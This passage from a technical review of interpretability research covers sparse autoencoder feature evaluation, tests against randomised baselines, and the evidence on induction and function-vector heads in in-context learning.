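Some of these errors come from the choice of examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B (42 layers, counted from 0). A language model given only the examples that activated the feature most strongly described it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the feature's whole range of activation also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", so the feature partly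 tracks spelling. A description that covered these words identified the active tokens with 95% accuracy, compared with 80% for the narrower one.

For a feature about food and leftovers at layer 32, however, the wider sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, with 57% accuracy, while the strongest examples produced one with 89% accuracy. No single way of choosing examples worked for both features.

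### The same scores from untrained networks

The auto-interpretability score is meant to catch bad feature descriptions. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a common version, in which a language model guesses from the description whether the feature is active in each passage, and the score is the share of passages it gets right. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

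Heap and colleagues asked whether a high score is evidence that the network has learned anything. They trained TopK sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
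| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text, sampled 100 features from it, and had Llama 3.1 70B write and test descriptions of them. In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of the trained model and all three randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The randomised versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar between the trained and randomised versions. The pattern persisted when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text or changed the number of features.

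The control keeps every trained weight except the embeddings, but a token no longer has the same vector wherever it occurs. The fully re-randomised model has consistent token vectors but no learned weights. Only the control scored near chance, so consistent token vectors mattered far more to the score than learned weights did.

In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, a layer 4 feature responds to the word "papers", and its description correctly identifies that word. In the fully re-randomised version, a layer 20 feature responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the language model that wrote its description called it nouns for people or entities with possession or authority. A random network cannot have learned that concept, so the describing model must have read it into the examples.

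Random layers preserve token identity partly because the residual stream is a sum. The embedding of "papers" remains one of its terms however many random outputs the later layers add. Heap and colleagues also give a more general argument. Suppose the input is in superposition, so that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a list of mostly inactive features, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

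$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same features $z$ remain, but in new directions, and an SAE may find them again. Toy experiments suggested that random networks might even make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of these effects explains their results on Pythia.

They did find a measure that separated trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they took its strongest examples and added up its activation on each distinct token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the token entropy is

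$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that responds only to "Security" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as expected if later features depend less on particular words. In the randomised models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The control had high entropy at every depth, so high entropy alone does not show that a feature is abstract.

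Entropy is more useful in combination with the score. In the randomised versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that responded to a wider variety of tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens in a way that a description could predict. These features are better evidence of learning than a high average score, which could come mostly from single-token features.

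A token feature can reliably detect its token and still reveal nothing that the model learned. SAEs do find features with describable triggers, but in Heap and colleagues' larger models, a high average interpretability score did not show that training had produced those features. Their result doesn't undermine the evidence that early layers assemble words, because that evidence comes from interventions and from how well the model can use the assembled word.

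In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential earlier paper with more encouraging results, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. According to Heap and colleagues, auto-interpretability scores in that work clearly separated the trained transformer from a random one. The two results are compatible if the scores separate trained from random models less well as models grow, and Heap and colleagues did find a larger gap in their smaller models. The results may also differ because Bricken and colleagues decomposed neuron activations, whereas the residual stream carries each token's embedding forward directly. Nobody has varied model size and SAE location separately to find out which matters.

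*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features outscored those from other ways of dividing up activations, especially in early layers. Given the random-network result, part of that advantage may come from features that detect single tokens, since token entropy in trained Pythia models is lowest in those layers.

### Randomising the autoencoder instead

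Another way to test the score is to keep the trained language model but randomise all the SAE's weights, as Paulo and colleagues did. The random SAE's median fuzzing accuracy on Gemma 2 9B was 55%, compared with 76% for a trained SAE and about 50% for guessing. So the score does detect when an SAE has learned nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with either the decoder or the encoder frozen at its random starting values. In a third version, the decoder directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

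These restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four measures:

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to what the model outputs | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The auto-interpretability result is less surprising than it looks, because the score depends on when a feature is active. The encoder controls this, and it can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model uses the decoder's directions. The result for targeted edits is more damaging because editing is a causal test.

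The version with movable directions is a weak null baseline because training can still change the directions substantially. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its own length. That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. The versions with a fully frozen half are stricter.

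Korznikov and colleagues also tested four types of SAE on artificial data built from known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

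Heap and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so the failures of the other three types cannot explain their result. It is unknown whether real models store 32 features per dimension, as this artificial data did, and recovery rates might be better if they store fewer. But the experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

### What activates a feature and what it does

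Most of the evidence so far concerns which inputs activate a feature, and claims about how a feature affects the model's output need separate tests. For example, Paulo and colleagues found a feature at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the inputs that activate it have no simple description.

To score output-side descriptions, they strengthened a feature while the model generated up to eight tokens. A second language model then estimated how much more likely the description $d$ was, given the altered text $y'$, than it was given ordinary text $y$:

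$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(d \mid y') - \log p(d \mid y)\right]$$

A strong enough intervention could make the model output the same word every time, which would make any feature look interpretable, so Paulo and colleagues compared interventions that changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Intervention scores rose in later layers, but random directions scored poorly even in those layers. At layer 32, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, which suggests that some features have clear effects even though what activates them is hard to explain.

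Paulo and colleagues attribute the rise to later layers being closer to the output. Their method also favours features near the output, because it bases each description only on changes in next-token probabilities. It might miss an important effect of an early feature, such as changing how the model interprets a later sentence.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trend in Gemma-2-2B. They strengthened a feature in contexts where it was already active and recorded which tokens became more or less likely. Their output score for a description of the feature is the share of the total logit increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for covering tokens that became less likely. For example, suppose a feature raises the logits of "cute", "lovely" and "table" by 3, 2 and 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1. A description that covers "cute", "lovely" and "fierce" scores $5/6 - 1/6$, or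 about 0.67.

| Layer (counted from 0) | Output score before refinement | Output score after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.313 | 0.714 |
| 12 | 0.276 | 0.664 |
| 18 | 0.338 | 0.719 |
| 24 | 0.468 | 0.697 |

Before refinement, the score at layer 24 was twice that at layer 0. Up to ten rounds of revision by the agent almost removed the difference, which suggests that the effects of early features may be possible to describe. But the agent could see its scores and change the prompts and intervention strength as well as the wording, so some of the improvement may come from finding conditions that suited a description. A second language model, given the same evidence, agreed with 87.1% of the pass or fail decisions. This reduces the concern about errors by one judge but does not test whether the effects appear under other conditions.

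A feature's input and output descriptions can both be good and still differ in meaning, as they did for 70.7% of the 215 features whose descriptions both passed. A layer 12 feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, which is a sensible connection. A layer 0 feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry", with no established connection. The exact percentage depends on judgement, since two human annotators classified the relation the same way for only 70% of a 40-feature sample.

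The tendency for late features to be easier to explain by their effects does not appear in every test. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested a model trained to explain SAE features at five depths in Gemma-2-9B. From 70% to 90% of the way through the network, the model's input score recovered and stayed above 80%, but its output score fell to the lowest of the five. One possible reason is that SAEExplainer writes a single description to cover both a feature's inputs and its effects, whereas Paulo and colleagues wrote theirs from the effects alone.

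Input-side scores do not follow one pattern either. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that scores in Pythia-160M fell in deeper layers, both for SAE features and for the small attention units that its own method extracts. It suggests that deeper units may respond to more unrelated things, or that automated scoring may miss dependencies between distant tokens. The second explanation is plausible because scoring methods often use short excerpts. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, gave the model that wrote their feature descriptions passages of 32 tokens, and expected to miss features that depend on longer contexts.

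It isn't clear that either explanation is enough. Heap and colleagues found that scores declined with depth in Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters, with similar results for trained and randomised versions. A randomised network has learned no long-range dependencies for the scorer to miss, so something else must contribute. Random layers may gradually obscure the token's embedding. Scores did not decline overall in Pythia-1B. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that scores were lowest in the earliest layers and roughly constant after the first few.

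Features are less tied to particular layers than these comparisons imply. For each of several models, Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all layers. A feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but that layer could differ between tokens. Variation across layers was about a hundred times greater over many tokens combined than for a single token. An SAE trained on only one layer cannot detect these differences.

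### Early features that direct readouts miss

Researchers often read a feature's effect from the weights instead of running interventions. Using the logit lens, they multiply the feature's decoder direction $v$ by the unembedding matrix $U^{\top}$ and list the highest-scoring tokens. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) treats such a list as a faithful explanation of the feature's role. This may be reasonable for some features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, found that about a quarter of features in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models directly predict output tokens.

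The steering work also used these token lists to choose which features to amplify, and reported gains in Gemma-2-9B. Liu and colleagues did not see those gains at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, where filtering features this way did slightly worse than no filtering. Their result limits how far the original finding generalises but does not refute it, because they also used different prompts, a different judge and a different rule for setting intervention strength.

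For early features, the direct readout has a more basic problem. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, point out that it ignores everything later layers do with the feature. If $J_A$ and $J_M$ describe how a later layer's attention and MLP outputs respond to a small change in the stream, then the change leaves that layer multiplied by

$$(I + J_M)(I + J_A) = I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A$$

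The direct readout keeps only $I$, the path that bypasses both blocks in each later layer. At layer 24 of a 26-layer model, one later layer remains, so the readout keeps one term out of four. At layer 0, 25 later layers remain, and the full product has $2^{50}$ terms. Many of them may be tiny, but an early feature has far more indirect routes to the output than a late one.

Query Lens includes these routes by multiplying the direction by the factors for all later layers before applying the unembedding:

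$$s = U^{\top}\left[\prod_{k>\ell}(I+J_M^{k})(I+J_A^{k})\right]v$$

For one layer 1 feature, the direct readout gives fragments such as "anwhile", "theless" and "pie". Query Lens gives "Everest", "summit", "GoPro", "Leica" and "film", which Lee and colleagues summarise as travel documentary filmmaking. This list is not evidence that layer 1 represents travel films, because the calculation includes all the later layers.

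A companion version works backwards through the earlier layers to find which input token changes would most increase a feature's activation. This matters for token features because, as Liu and colleagues observe, direct readouts in shallow layers often list tokens similar to the ones that activate the feature, and such a list can be mistaken for evidence about the output.

Both versions of Query Lens are linear approximations around a particular text, so they estimate the effect of a small change to a feature in that text. A large intervention, or the same feature in another context, could have a different effect.

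## Induction heads as a copying mechanism

Early features can affect the output through later layers that use them. The induction circuit is the best-known case in which researchers can trace the steps. A head in one layer adds information to the residual stream, and a head in a later layer uses it to find a token and copy it. The narrow claim is that trained transformers contain heads that use this circuit to continue repeated sequences. Whether the same heads explain in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using its prompt, needs separate evidence.

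### How two heads continue a sequence

In the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, a model that uses the repetition should predict C after the second B.

The first head is a previous-token head, the kind Trott tracked through training. At every position, it copies the preceding token's identity into the stream. Position 3 then holds the information that its own token is C and that the token before it was B.

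The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms a query from the current token, B, and compares that query with keys that record which token came before each position. Position 3 matches because B came before it. Position 2 contains B but doesn't match, because the token before it is A. The head therefore attends to position 3, copies the identity of C, and raises C's logit.

Matching and copying use different weights. The query and key weights form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output weights form the OV circuit, which determines what it writes. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let the matrix $P$ describe how the previous-token head copies a token forward. Ignoring position information and normalisation, and taking the query from the current token alone, the induction head's attention score is

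$$s_{ij} = e_i W_{QK}\,(e_j + e_{j-1}P)^{\top} = e_i W_{QK}\, e_j^{\top} + e_i \left(W_{QK} P^{\top}\right) e_{j-1}^{\top}$$

The last term does the matching. If $W_{QK}P^{\top}$ pairs every token with itself, the term is large wherever the token before position $j$ is the same as the current token. Researchers call this key composition, or K-composition, because the later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. If $a_{ij}$ are the resulting attention weights, the head's direct contribution to the logits is

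$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, e_j\, W_{OV} W_U$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding. The head copies if this product raises each token's own logit.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report that every induction head in the small attention-only models they had analysed from the weights had both the matching term and a copying matrix. One-layer models had no induction heads, as the account predicts, because the second head needs the first head's output. They also altered the architecture so that each key blended the current token's key with the previous token's, which partly supplies the shift that otherwise comes from a previous-token head. This altered the point in training at which induction heads formed.

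*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) shows the same split between layers developing in a small model trained on a copying task. At training step 120, no head showed a previous-token or induction pattern. By step 200, the loss had dropped, the heads in layer 0 attended to the previous token, and those in layer 1 were induction heads.

### Other ways to build the same head

The two-head circuit is a minimal version of the mechanism, and even small models can depart from it. Researchers first described the circuit in a two-layer model without MLPs, where their diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads. One of the researchers later reported that a software bug had distorted the diagram. The corrected version kept the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Such a head could make the search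 more selective, so that after "A B", for example, it favours an earlier B that also followed an A.

GPT-2 may instead use a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism, for which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence. This mechanism relies on GPT-2 adding position vectors to the residual stream. In the sequence A B C A B, an earlier head at position 5 would attend to position 2, where B last occurred, and copy that position's vector. The induction head would then shift the vector by one and attend to position 3. The earlier head changes the induction head's query rather than its key. Both circuits produce the same attention pattern and prediction, so behavioural tests alone can't distinguish them.

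In larger models, the evidence for induction heads is mostly behavioural. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer them in models with MLPs, and Barez and colleagues still describe the mechanism in such models as more complex.

### The induction score

The standard test gives the model a sequence of random tokens twice. Random tokens have no grammar or common phrases, so the second copy is predictable only from the first. For a sequence of $N$ tokens, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) defines a head's induction score as

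$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

This score is the average attention that each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its match in the first. In the sequence A B C D A B C D, where $N = 4$, the weights run from position 5 to 2, from 6 to 3, and from 7 to 4. If they are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the score is 2.70/3, or 0.90. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.17, or about 0.0007 if each copy had 1,000 tokens instead of four, so a score is hard to interpret without the chance level for that length.

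The matching score does not measure copying, although Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by both matching and copying. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that a high matching score is enough to identify induction heads, because nearly all heads have some copying ability, so it does little to distinguish them.

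Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a case where leaving out copying matters. They estimated which training examples most strengthened an induction head, then retrained the model with extra copies of those examples. The head gained less when they chose examples by their effect on matching alone than when they chose them by their effect on the copied token's logit.

Chen and colleagues also give some support to the simpler measure, the matching score. When they removed the main induction head in Pythia-14M at different points in training, the drop in the correct token's logit closely tracked the matching score, including when they added or withheld influential training examples. So matching can be a good proxy for the development of a head that also copies, but it isn't a safe way to decide which heads in a larger model do both. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic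 agreement in language models* (2026) applied separate thresholds for matching and copying to the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and seven passed both.

### How widely the heads occur

Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and found induction heads in all that had more than one layer. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) later found them in eight small open models from three families. Each model's highest induction score was between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 by chance.

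Induction heads also share a property that can be measured without running the model. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) calculated how strongly each head's weights are coupled to rotary position encoding in four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters. Heads with higher induction scores tended to have weaker coupling (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74), as expected of heads that search by content rather than distance. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were among the 7–30% of heads with the weakest coupling. Many other heads also had weak coupling, so the measure can narrow the search for induction heads but can't identify them on its own.

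### Removing the heads

A high score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on that head. Saldaña Ulloa set the output of each model's top-scoring head to zero and measured the change in a score for completing copied sequences. The study compared this with the effect of zeroing 24 randomly chosen heads, and separately tested removing the whole MLP in the top-scoring head's layer.

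| Model | Top induction score | Effect of removing the head | Head's effect relative to random heads (standard deviations) | Effect of removing the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.946 | 0.097 | −0.09 | 0.258 |
| GPT-2 | 0.935 | −0.056 | −1.50 | 0.123 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.964 | 0.009 | 0.08 | 0.109 |
| OPT-125M | 0.937 | 0.466 | 9.57 | 0.144 |
| OPT-350M | 0.949 | 0.039 | 0.48 | 0.096 |
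| Pythia-70M | 0.869 | 1.413 | 0.89 | 2.158 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.978 | 1.652 | 4.25 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.971 | 0.094 | 2.07 | −0.270 |

The best head clearly matters in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, and probably in Pythia-410M. In the GPT-2 models, removing it has no more effect than removing a random head, despite scores above 0.93. Without the random heads for comparison, the best head could also seem important in Pythia-70M, where its effect of 1.413 is the second largest in the table but is within one standard deviation of the random average. Even in Pythia-160M, the change is only about 9% of the size of the starting score, so most of the copying ability remains after the best head is removed.

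Removing the MLP had a larger effect than removing the head in five of the eight models, so Saldaña Ulloa doesn't claim that attention matters more than the MLP for copying. The comparison is uneven, though, because the MLP is an entire block while the head is one of several in its layer, and the random baseline covers only heads. In OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, where the evidence for the head is strongest, removing the head had the larger effect.

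Removing one head would be too weak a test if several heads contribute to copying. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) replaced the outputs of each model's five highest-scoring heads with their averages. This removed between 3.6% (GPT-2 Large) and 63.7% of the copying gain, which is the improvement in prediction when a block of random tokens repeats. GPT-2 Medium lost 4.7%.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that a circuit of three to six heads is necessary for induction in every model tested. Xu selected heads that attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as expected by chance, then set their outputs to zero. In Pythia-410M, accuracy fell to 0%. Zeroing random heads from the same layers had much smaller effects.

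Differences in the test sequences and in baseline accuracy help reconcile these results. Xu's sequences contain one pair, A B, followed by random filler and a second A, so the model has only a single earlier example, whereas a repeated block offers a longer match with every token. The larger models also rarely completed the pattern even before ablation, with accuracies of 4.05% for Pythia-1B, 1.00% for OLMo-1B and 4.80% for OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters in total. A modest fall in the right token's logit could therefore remove nearly all of their accuracy. Xu's experiment is good evidence that these heads contribute more than their neighbours, but weaker evidence that a model can't copy without them.

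### Shifting roles and conflicting ablations

Another reason removal does limited harm may be that heads can share or exchange roles. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this when they changed the training data instead of removing heads. In Pythia-14M, induction scores moved by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction across heads. In Pythia-160M, some heads weakened while others grew stronger, and one head's score fell by 0.26 as it stopped behaving like an induction head. They present this as a preliminary observation, and it concerns what a network learns under altered training, not whether other heads compensate immediately when a researcher removes one from a trained model.

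Which head ranks first also depends on when and how researchers look. Saldaña Ulloa's top head in Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4, is one of the five that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists for that model. Chen and colleagues studied head 10 of layer 5 during the first 800 steps of their own training run, and that head isn't on the list for the finished model.

The choice of ablation method can also change the result. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats replacing a component's activation with zero and replacing it with the average as different doses of an intervention, because they can shift the activation by different amounts.

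In a small independent experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zero ablation and mean ablation gave very different results. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 12, found a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a recent word, and then ablated that layer's heads one at a time. Replacing head 3's output with zeros cut the feature's activation by 57%, which made the head look like the feature's main source. Replacing it with its average output instead raised the activation by 7%. The largest change under mean ablation was a 14% rise from ablating head 2, which had shown almost no effect under zero ablation.

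Replacing head 3's output with its average isn't necessarily better than replacing it with zero. The experimenter computed the average over the same copying prompts, so it may have preserved part of whatever signal the head writes when a word repeats. With zero, later layers may be processing an output they never received from that head before. The experiment covered one layer of one model, and the percentages come from a single run. Still, a claim that a particular head drives a particular feature should hold under both methods, and the claim about head 3 did not.

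### Giving the model another way to copy

Training a model that has less need for induction heads tests their function without removing anything. About 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a common training corpus, already appear earlier in their 4,000-token context, so ordinary models have good reason to learn copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, added a component at the output that can point to an earlier position and copy the token there. The model's prediction becomes

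$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual prediction, $p_{\text{copy}}$ covers only tokens already in the context, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the model sets at each position. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction, with no labels for when to copy.

Godey and Artzi counted heads with an induction score above 0.3 on 64 random tokens repeated once. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models with the copying component had 4 such heads, compared with 13–15 in ordinary models of the same size, but copied better. On repeated sequences totaling 2,048 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model predicted the second half worse than uniform guessing would, even though the sequences fit within its training context. The corresponding model with the copying component was almost perfect. High induction scores on short sequences therefore don't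 guarantee reliable copying over long distances.

The number of induction heads fell from 13–15 to 4 when another component could do the copying, which supports the view that copying is their function. The new component still has to find the right position, which may be why some induction heads remain.

The behavioural finding has held up, since heads that match and continue random repeated sequences appear across model families and sizes. The proposed circuit, in which a previous-token head feeds an induction head through key composition, explains small attention-only models well. However, GPT-2 may use a different circuit, and the evidence from larger models doesn't establish which one they use.

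## Whether induction heads explain in-context learning

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues proposed that the heads that copy repeated sequences might also produce most in-context learning in large transformers. They suggested that these heads can match approximately as well as exactly. If "A* B*" occurs in a text and A, which resembles A*, appears later, such a head would predict B, which resembles B*. For example, if A* is a French word and A is its English translation, the head could help translate a sentence word by word. They described their evidence for this hypothesis as preliminary and indirect.

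### Six lines of evidence

| Line of evidence | Kind | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same short window of training | Correlational | All sizes, up to 13 billion parameters |
| In-context learning appears earlier when the architecture makes induction heads easier to form | Causal | One and two layers |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | One to six layers |
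| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Selected examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The weights explain how the heads copy, and the same mechanism could match abstract features | Mechanistic | Small attention-only models |
| Large models look like small ones on the same measurements | Analogy | Small models, extended to large ones |

For the first line of evidence, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this gain rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) to about 0.4. A gain of 0.4 nats means the right token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads,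 showed no such rise. But other mechanisms could have formed at the same time, especially in larger models, which have more heads to combine.

The second line of evidence comes from the architecture that blends each token's key with the previous token's. With this change, one-layer models acquired the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. This suggests induction is enough to produce in-context learning in very small models, but larger models may produce it in other ways.

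The ablations are the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the drop in loss from early to late tokens. Olsson and colleagues considered the ablation evidence only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they ran no ablations on their larger models. Removing most other heads increased the drop. Because the drop can grow when a model gets worse at predicting the early token, a larger drop doesn't always mean better use of context.

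The examples from the 13-billion-parameter model show that a head that copies random sequences can also match abstract patterns. In one test, each line of text followed a template, such as a month and then an animal, and ended with a number identifying the template. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to the line with "April fish", which follows the same template, and less to "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different one. In similar problems, it placed about 65% of its attention on the correct lines. These examples cover only a few chosen heads, so they don't establish how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

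All the causal evidence therefore came from small models, although the hypothesis was about large ones. For large models, Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as medium-strength and correlational.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

The measure in these experiments is the token-loss difference:

$$\Delta L = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss at token $t$. Many researchers use "in-context learning" for something else, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the model should answer "Cairo". The usual measure of this ability is few-shot accuracy, the share of new questions that the model answers correctly. Olsson and colleagues discussed both meanings and chose the loss measure because it doesn't depend on a particular choice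 of tasks.

That choice favours copying. When they compared predictions for the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the jump, most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The model became better at completing "The Dursleys", but worse at the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found that 31.7% of the tokens in their training text completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same context. There is more to copy by token 500 than by token 50, so copying increases the token-loss difference. In the capitals example, "Cairo" appears nowhere in the prompt, so literal copying cannot produce it.

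Few-shot performance and the token-loss difference can move in opposite directions. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tracked both while training 3-billion-parameter models. Few-shot performance improved, but the token-loss difference shrank because predictions of early tokens improved faster than those of later ones.

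Some studies use "in-context learning" to mean copying. Saldaña Ulloa's in-context learning score, for example, measures how well a model completes copied sequences, so the ablations that lowered it are not evidence about few-shot tasks. Across the study's eight models, those with stronger induction heads tended to gain more from context, but the correlation (0.57) was not statistically significant.

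### Function-vector heads

Research groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel independently found that models form a compact representation of the task shown in a few-shot prompt. Todd's group called it a function vector. In an example from *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026), inserting a function vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. Function-vector heads are the attention heads whose outputs carry this information about the task.

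Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. To score a head, they first averaged its output over intact prompts for a task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced the head's output with the stored average $\bar a$. The score is the resulting increase in the probability of the correct answer $y$:

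$$S_{FV} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\; a := \bar a) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and the replacement raises it to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

"Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?" (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models, taking the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. An experiment that removes many induction heads may therefore remove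 function-vector heads as well.

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1–20% of heads with their averages and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. At first they simply removed the highest-scoring induction heads or the highest-scoring function-vector heads. Removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as earlier studies had found, but removing function-vector heads hurt it even more.

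They then repeated the experiment, but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused large drops in performance, and the gap widened with model size. The two kinds of head had similar effects only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters.

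The result reversed when measured by token-loss difference. Removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Each side's result therefore depends largely on what it measured.

The comparison favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers but selected induction heads by where they attend. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents a head from scoring well merely because it suits the test tasks, but function-vector heads still have the advantage of having been chosen for the kind of effect being tested. The exclusion rule adds to this advantage by leaving in place the heads with the largest known effects on few-shot answers. In the seven models without overlap, however, the rule makes no difference until the experiment removes more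 than 2% of heads. The results are good evidence that heads that copy without carrying task information contribute little to few-shot accuracy, but they don't show that induction is useless in heads that do both.

The function-vector account is also incomplete. Adding function vectors to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in most models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* reports that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads write the task signal while others counteract it.

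Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterward. Many eventual function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse, and they suggest that induction may help the more complex mechanism develop. Alternatively, these heads may add other functions to induction, which would lower their induction scores. Observing ordinary training cannot show whether the induction stage is necessary.

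### Changing how much a model learns to copy

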